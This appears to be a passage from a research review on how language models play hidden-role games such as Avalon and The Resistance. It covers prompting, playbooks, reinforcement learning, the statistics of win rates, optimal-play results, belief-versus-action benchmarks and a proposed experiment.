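Leaders on the good side chose winning teams 83.0% of the time with CodeAct, compared with 70.7% with chain of thought. They would do so about 54% of the time if Merlin always chose a team with no evil players and the other three good players included themselves and guessed the rest. The gain in games won is less certain, because it is the difference between 19 wins in 30 games (63.3%) and 16 in 30 (53.3%).

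In the published program, the code may be doing little of this. GPT-4 works out in prose that Players 2, 4 and 7 are Good because their quest succeeded, that Player 1 is Evil, and that Player 3 is therefore Good. The program only writes these conclusions into a list. With four Good players found, the other three must be Evil, but the program marks Player 6 as Good because it has "already" found two Evil players, although the game has three. GPT-4 ends up choosing Players 2, 3, 4 and 6, which leaves out Player 7, whom it had worked out was Good, and includes Player 6, who must be Evil. On a fifth quest that team still succeeds, because one saboteur isn't enough to make it fail.

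CodeAct's gain could come from better role beliefs rather than better decision-making. Retrieving old results and reasoning through them helps a leader work out who is Evil, which is most of what picking a team requires. Shi and colleagues didn't ask the leaders whom they suspected, and their measure can't distinguish a leader who identified the Evil players from one who made a mistake and succeeded anyway.

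### SocialGym: written advice for Resistance players

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten models across 22 social games. These include the original Resistance, with three Resistance members against two Spies and no Merlin, but not Avalon. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest is GPT-5-mini.

In Resistance, the three GPT models proposed a team with a Spy on it 43% to 53% of the time, compared with 79% for random teams. A better baseline is a leader who always picks himself and chooses the rest at random, which would put a Spy on the team roughly 65% of the time. The GPT models beat that too, so they had learned something about who the Spies were. Most of the open models stayed near 79%, which means they didn't even get the full benefit of putting themselves on the team.

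GPT-5-mini had the best rating on the Resistance side but only a middling one as a Spy. Confusion about sides can't explain its weaker Spy rating.

He and colleagues then tested whether written advice could improve play. GPT-5-mini read ten of its own games and wrote a playbook, which barely changed its results in The Resistance. Its win rate rose from 33% to 37% as the Spies and from 67% to 68% as the Resistance.

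Another playbook, written from the rules alone and then revised twice, included the advice that Spies should fail every mission that included both of them, which gives both away. Spies with this advice won 2% of 60 games, down from 33%, against opponents who had no playbook. Bad strategy was enough to cause these losses even though the Spies knew every player's side throughout.

### Training on wins

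Unlike prompts and playbooks, training changes the model itself. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used SocialGym to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider. They kept Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing. Avalon, which is based on Resistance, was not used in this study either.

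The model first learned to imitate moves from games that stronger models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with the result of the game as the reward. It played each deal of roles eight times, and its results were compared only within that deal, so it got no credit for an easy deal. Its opponent was Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google.

| Qwen3-4B | Wins, trained games | Wins, held-out games | Votes on a hidden player, trained games | Votes on a hidden player, held-out games |
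|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% | 41% | 38% |
| With a playbook by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% | not given | not given |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% | 63% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% | 82% | 64% |

The best prompting method tested, the playbook, added about 6 points across the six games. Training added 48 points on the trained games and 16 on the others.

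The second of those gains is less certain, because the 54.4% comes from the point in training where held-out results were best. When He and colleagues repeated the run, the held-out win rate was back to 38.1% at the same point, and ten lighter runs ended at 45.8% on average. Training works, but it probably helps less in unfamiliar games than the 54.4% suggests.

Role identification seems to have improved along with the wins, since the majority side voted for hidden opponents more often. But votes are a loose measure of belief. In one Werewolves game, the Seer names two suspects and the other three villagers repeat most of the speech word for word. One of them, Shirley, repeats the complaint that people are "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". All four then vote out a werewolf. The three villagers needed only to follow the Seer, which is good play but requires no deduction. The voting figures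 exclude Resistance because its players vote on teams.

The Resistance results show how much the Spies' play matters. After 180 rounds of training, Spies played a fail on 98% of their missions and won 52 of 60 games. After 240 rounds, they played a fail on 60% and won 27 games. They had the same information as before but played worse. Malformed moves also became more common in the held-out games, so the drop in sabotage may not fully explain the lost wins.

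Reinforcement learning raised the hidden players' win rate against Gemma from 51.9% to 74.4%, but their win rate against a model they hadn't trained with stayed at 37.5%, so they had apparently learned what fooled Gemma in particular. The majority side improved against both models.

#### Training on Avalon itself

Zhang and colleagues trained on Avalon, where wins and losses were a poor training signal. A model that received only the result of each game went from winning about 23% of the time to about 39%, but averaged 25% during training. They attribute this to the length of the game. A player can lose after a good vote or win after a careless one, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of any single move.

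When roles were trained one at a time, only the Assassin improved steadily. It learned to say very little and focus on identifying Merlin. The Assassin's reward depends heavily on that single guess, whereas Merlin's depends on many votes and on hints that other players may ignore.

More specific rewards worked better. In one test, players voted on a team, read a message from the model, and voted again. After being trained to move the vote in a set direction, five models succeeded 11 to 21 percentage points more often. This is a gain in persuasion, and the task did not require the models to get better at finding Evil players.

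Training on both skills together gave the largest gains. One model controlled every player on a side and was rewarded for identifying roles and influencing group decisions, but not for winning. Its Avalon win rate still rose from near zero to between 65% and 75%. Role identification accuracy reached 85% to 90%, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better play.

A smaller test in Werewolf comes closest to separating the two. Without any training, Zhang and colleagues prompted five models to write down their role beliefs, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both:

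| Good's win rate | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

With the belief prompt already in place, planning added 1 to 7 points for every model. This suggests strategy was part of the problem, although the differences are small and nobody checked whether the beliefs stayed equally accurate. For Qwen3-4B, planning without the belief prompt cut the win rate almost in half, perhaps because a player who persuades the group to suspect the wrong person does more harm than one the group ignores.

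## What a win rate can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about how well language models play Avalon comes from counting wins. In AvalonBench, for example, GPT-3.5 as a Servant won 22.2% of its games with discussion, while the bot won 38.2% in the same role. Before explaining that difference, we should check how reliable it is.

### How much 30 games can show

A win rate from a few games is only a rough estimate of the rate over many games. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around it, calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such ranges contain the true rate. For a win rate p over n games, Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives

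(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.222 and n = 30, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.286 ± 0.162) / 1.128, or roughly 11% to 40%. The bot's 38.2% lies inside that range.

Light and colleagues report 30 games, but no whole number of wins in 30 games gives 22.2%. Six wins in 27 games would, with almost the same interval. A player as good as the bot would win six or fewer of 27 games about 6% of the time. GPT-3.5 was therefore probably worse than the bot, but this result alone is weak evidence. Its 11.1% win rate without discussion is stronger evidence, because the top of that interval is only about 28%.

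If the model had won eight of 36 games, also 22.2%, the interval would just have excluded the bot's rate. But a model with a true rate of 22.2% would win eight or fewer of 36 games only about half the time. A researcher would need about 70 games with the model to detect the difference four times in five, given that the bot's rate already comes from 1,000 games. If neither rate had been measured, the researcher would need about 130 games with each player.

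Detecting a smaller difference takes far more games, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number required. In Light and colleagues' later run, GPT-4-turbo won 20% and GPT-3.5 won 15%, with about 20 games each. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 900 games per model.

Counting players instead of games can also make a sample look larger than it is. Serrino and colleagues list 1,675 results for humans in all-human games, 1,005 as Good and 670 as Evil. These numbers fit 335 five-player games, with each game counted once per player. But teammates always win or lose together, so the results of three Good players in one game are not independent. The standard error of Good's 40.3% win rate should be about 2.7 percentage points, not the published 1.5.

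### What else moves the rate

Avalon does not give the two sides equal chances. In WhoaWhoa's *Avalon*, a collection of logs from a website where friends play the game, Evil won 56% of 12,228 games. In games with Merlin, Good passed three quests 68% of the time, but Evil won 57% of games, often by identifying Merlin. A player who wins 43% of these games as Good is therefore doing about as well as one who wins 57% as Evil.

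An overall win rate depends partly on which roles a player drew. DeepRole, an agent by Serrino and colleagues that plays without talking, won 60.0% of its 80 games with four humans, compared with 48.1% for humans in all-human games. But DeepRole was Evil in 43 of those 80 games, or 54%, while the expected share is 40% because two of the five players are Evil. If it had been Evil 40% of the time and won at the same rate on each side, it would have won 57.8% of its games. About a fifth of its lead over humans therefore came from being Evil more often than expected.

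Opponents affect win rates even more. GRAIL, the agent with a probability model, won 9 of 20 games against one Evil team and 18 of 20 against another, so two agents' win rates are comparable only if both agents faced the same opponents.

A player's win rate depends partly on its teammates, so it can overstate or understate the player's skill. When a human replaced one Good player in a group of five DeepRoles, Good's win rate fell from 34.4% to 25.6%. In AvalonBench, one Servant can block an all-Good team no matter how well the others reason. A test that replaces a single player also measures how well the newcomer's habits fit those of its teammates. If the same model fills a whole side, its strengths are easier to see, but its players may share the same blind spots.

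A low win rate may also partly reflect unclear or conflicting instructions in the prompt. AvalonBench's instruction not to pose as other roles may have hurt players' performance, and a longer prompt helped the untrained model in Saad and colleagues' reading test.

### What optimal play would yield

Exact solutions exist for small versions of the game. Carminati and colleagues calculated Good's best possible win rate for different sets of special roles:

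| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

Johansson's *Optimal Strategies for The Resistance* gives a short proof of the 30.0% figure. Good picks two of the five players at random and trusts them. It sends that pair on both two-player quests, and on the three-player quests it adds each of the other players in turn. The pair is all Good in three of the ten possible pairs. When it is, Good wins both two-player quests and at least one three-player quest, which is enough to win the game. Good therefore wins at least 30% of games whatever Evil does.

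Evil can hold Good to a 30% win rate by voting and proposing like Good players, passing every two-player quest, and failing every three-player quest it is on. From each failed quest, Good learns only that this trio includes an Evil player. Good therefore gets three guesses at which of the ten possible trios is all Good, which gives it a 3 in 10 chance of winning.

With two Mordreds, Merlin cannot see either Evil player, so he knows no more than a Servant. Good wins 30% of games without Merlin, and the Assassin has a one-in-three chance of guessing him, so if he were useless, Good should win about 20%. It wins 27.8% because even a special role that gives its holder no information can help Good coordinate. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller game in which two Good players hold cards with different labels and one Evil player holds neither. When everyone announces a label,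 the Evil player has to copy one of the two, so whoever announces the other is certainly Good.

These figures depend on generous assumptions about communication. Players can send private messages and use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without revealing anyone's input. This lets them imitate a trusted mediator who collects information and chooses teams, as long as more than half the players follow the protocol. The figures also assume that Good fixes its strategy first and that Evil knows that strategy. If Evil had to commit first, Good could agree on a long passphrase that Evil could not know, and anyone unable to say it would be exposed as Evil.

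Carminati and colleagues leave open how to calculate the best result when players can only talk publicly. Adding Merlin raises Good's win rate from 30% to 67% in the five-player solution, but in WhoaWhoa's logs of ordinary games, which mix table sizes, Good's win rate is lower with Merlin (43%) than without him (about 50%).

People do better than 30% without Merlin, probably because human Evil players give themselves away. Johansson reports from experience that people find it hard to behave the same way on both sides. Merlin gives himself away too. In the logs of five-player games, Assassins identified him 40% of the time, above the 33% expected by chance. Across all games, they found him about a third of the time when Good won the first three quests and almost half the time when Good needed all five, perhaps because he had to help more openly.

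No single win rate shows that a language model plays well. A weak Good team can exceed the win rate expected under optimal play if its opponents are careless, and a strong Good team can fall short of it if players cannot send private messages.

### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking players what they believe, though a player can answer correctly and still act badly. Some papers call the ability to report another person's beliefs "literal" theory of mind and the ability to act well on them "functional" theory of mind.

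*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and inference about other agents' beliefs on the same tasks. Two to four agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on while only another can reach it. Agents complete a task by getting the objects into the right state. At the end, they answer questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

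In the main result, seven leading models scored 0.0% for completing hard tasks but averaged 45.0% on belief questions. But the first figure counts only tasks that a model completed in all three tries, while the second is an average over single tries. The table averages the seven models' scores on both measures.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, single try | 18.7% | 5.2% |
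| Belief questions, single try | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Tasks completed, three tries out of three | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Belief questions, three tries out of three | 6.1% | 16.4% |

On hard tasks the gap is large either way. On standard tasks there is no gap, and two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. Missing runs for three models counted as failures, but the four models with complete runs show the same pattern.

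The way Juneja and colleagues created the hard tasks may explain part of this. A coding agent wrote new tasks after reading examples. For the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that a group of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2) had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were also among the seven models tested. This selection pushed the hard set towards tasks that models could not complete, but it did not select for difficult belief questions. Models answered those questions correctly more than twice as often in the hard set, so the questions were evidently easier there.

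The samples are also smaller than the benchmark's 300 tasks suggest, judging by the percentages and margins of error, which fit 40 tasks per set. A score of zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The questions also come at the end, when an agent may have learned something too late to use it. AvalonBench's deduction score has the same weakness.

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to an agent it could not reach, then sent irrelevant information to the partner it could reach. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to act in a room the partner could not enter. That agent may have known about the restriction and ignored it, or it may have lost track of it.

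*Belief Without Behavior*, from August 2026, describes a two-player test in which one agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to guide or mislead the other. Over ten rounds, the informed agent can move, look and change its facial expression, and it answers a question in every third round. At the end, the box nearest the other agent opens. Each model played 200 trials, split evenly between helping and misleading, with and without an instruction to consider the other agent's beliefs.

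None of the 11 models that process both images and text succeeded consistently. Most did not send clear signals through movement and gaze. One 14-billion-parameter model signaled clearly when it was supposed to help, but the other agent's choice of box had almost no relation to those signals. Several models mostly chose the same box whatever they saw, which could look like success when the reward was in that box.

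PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built component for tracking beliefs, succeeded in every condition, so the task is possible. But PCM-LLM differs from the other models in more than its belief tracker, so its success doesn't show that adding one would fix them. The test scored signals and choices but not whether a model's beliefs were correct. A model that failed may never have formed the right belief, although the paper's title suggests it did. The test used only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, one scenario and no human players, so it provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

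Both tests are only indirect evidence about Avalon. The household tasks include private goals but no fully hostile players, and agents often fail there by withholding useful information, which Merlin often has to do. In the box game, each agent knows from the start whether the other is an ally or a rival, whereas a Servant's main problem in Avalon is finding this out. Neither test requires a player to win a group vote or hide from an Assassin who hears the whole discussion. The tests make a gap between belief and action in Avalon more plausible, but they can't show how large it is.

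### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would correct the model's beliefs and measure how much of its disadvantage remains. Juneja and colleagues did something similar to check their tasks. They gave every agent all the private information and rejected any task the agents still could not complete. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were physically impossible.

In Avalon, the model should play a Servant, since Merlin and the Evil players already know who is on which side. Fixed programs would fill the other four seats, at first without discussion. The researcher would know exactly how each program chooses its votes and quest cards, and could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each pair of players is the Evil pair. Adding discussion would make an exact calculation impossible, because nobody knows how likely a Servant or a Minion is to say a given sentence.

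The model would play the same deals in four versions of the game:

- with the ordinary prompt
- with its own latest estimate of each pair's probability repeated before every decision
- with the exact Bayesian probabilities instead
- with the true roles

A program that plays well from the same Bayesian probabilities would provide the standard for strong play. It needs the same information as the model because a Servant can calculate the probabilities correctly from the quest results and still choose an Evil partner.

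Suppose, with invented figures, that the model wins 25% of games with the ordinary prompt and 40% with exact beliefs, while the program wins 50%. Better beliefs would close 15 points of the 25-point gap, and the remaining 10 points would be due to how the model plays. If repeating the model's own estimates to it raised its win rate to 30%, then 5 of those 15 points would also be due to how the model plays, because it had useful beliefs but wasn't using them.

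The version with true roles is harder to interpret because it turns the Servant into a second Merlin, who knows more than any Servant could work out. His accurate votes would also make the real Merlin harder to find, so Good might win more often for reasons unrelated to tracking. This version is more useful for catching plain errors of play. If a model playing a Servant has been told who is Evil and still proposes a team with an Evil player on it, mistaken beliefs about roles cannot explain the error.

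Another version could shuffle the names in the list of probabilities to check whether any benefit comes from the beliefs themselves. Detecting a difference between win rates of 40% and 50% four times in five would take about 390 games per version, though using the same deals in every version should reduce that number.

DeepRole would allow a harder test, because it already calculates role probabilities and four copies could fill the other seats. In Serrino and colleagues' results, the Good player in the fifth seat won 34.4% of games when it was another DeepRole and 25.6% when it was a human. A language model could play in that seat with and without DeepRole's probabilities, and researchers could compare its win rates with those two figures.

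Testing Merlin would instead require nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the Assassin believes. Before each vote, the researcher could tell Merlin how strongly the Assassin would suspect him after a vote for the team and after a vote against it. These figures could be exact if the Assassin were a program. If Merlin still cast a revealing vote when his vote could not change the result, he would have exposed himself needlessly, and a failure to track the Assassin's suspicions could not explain it.
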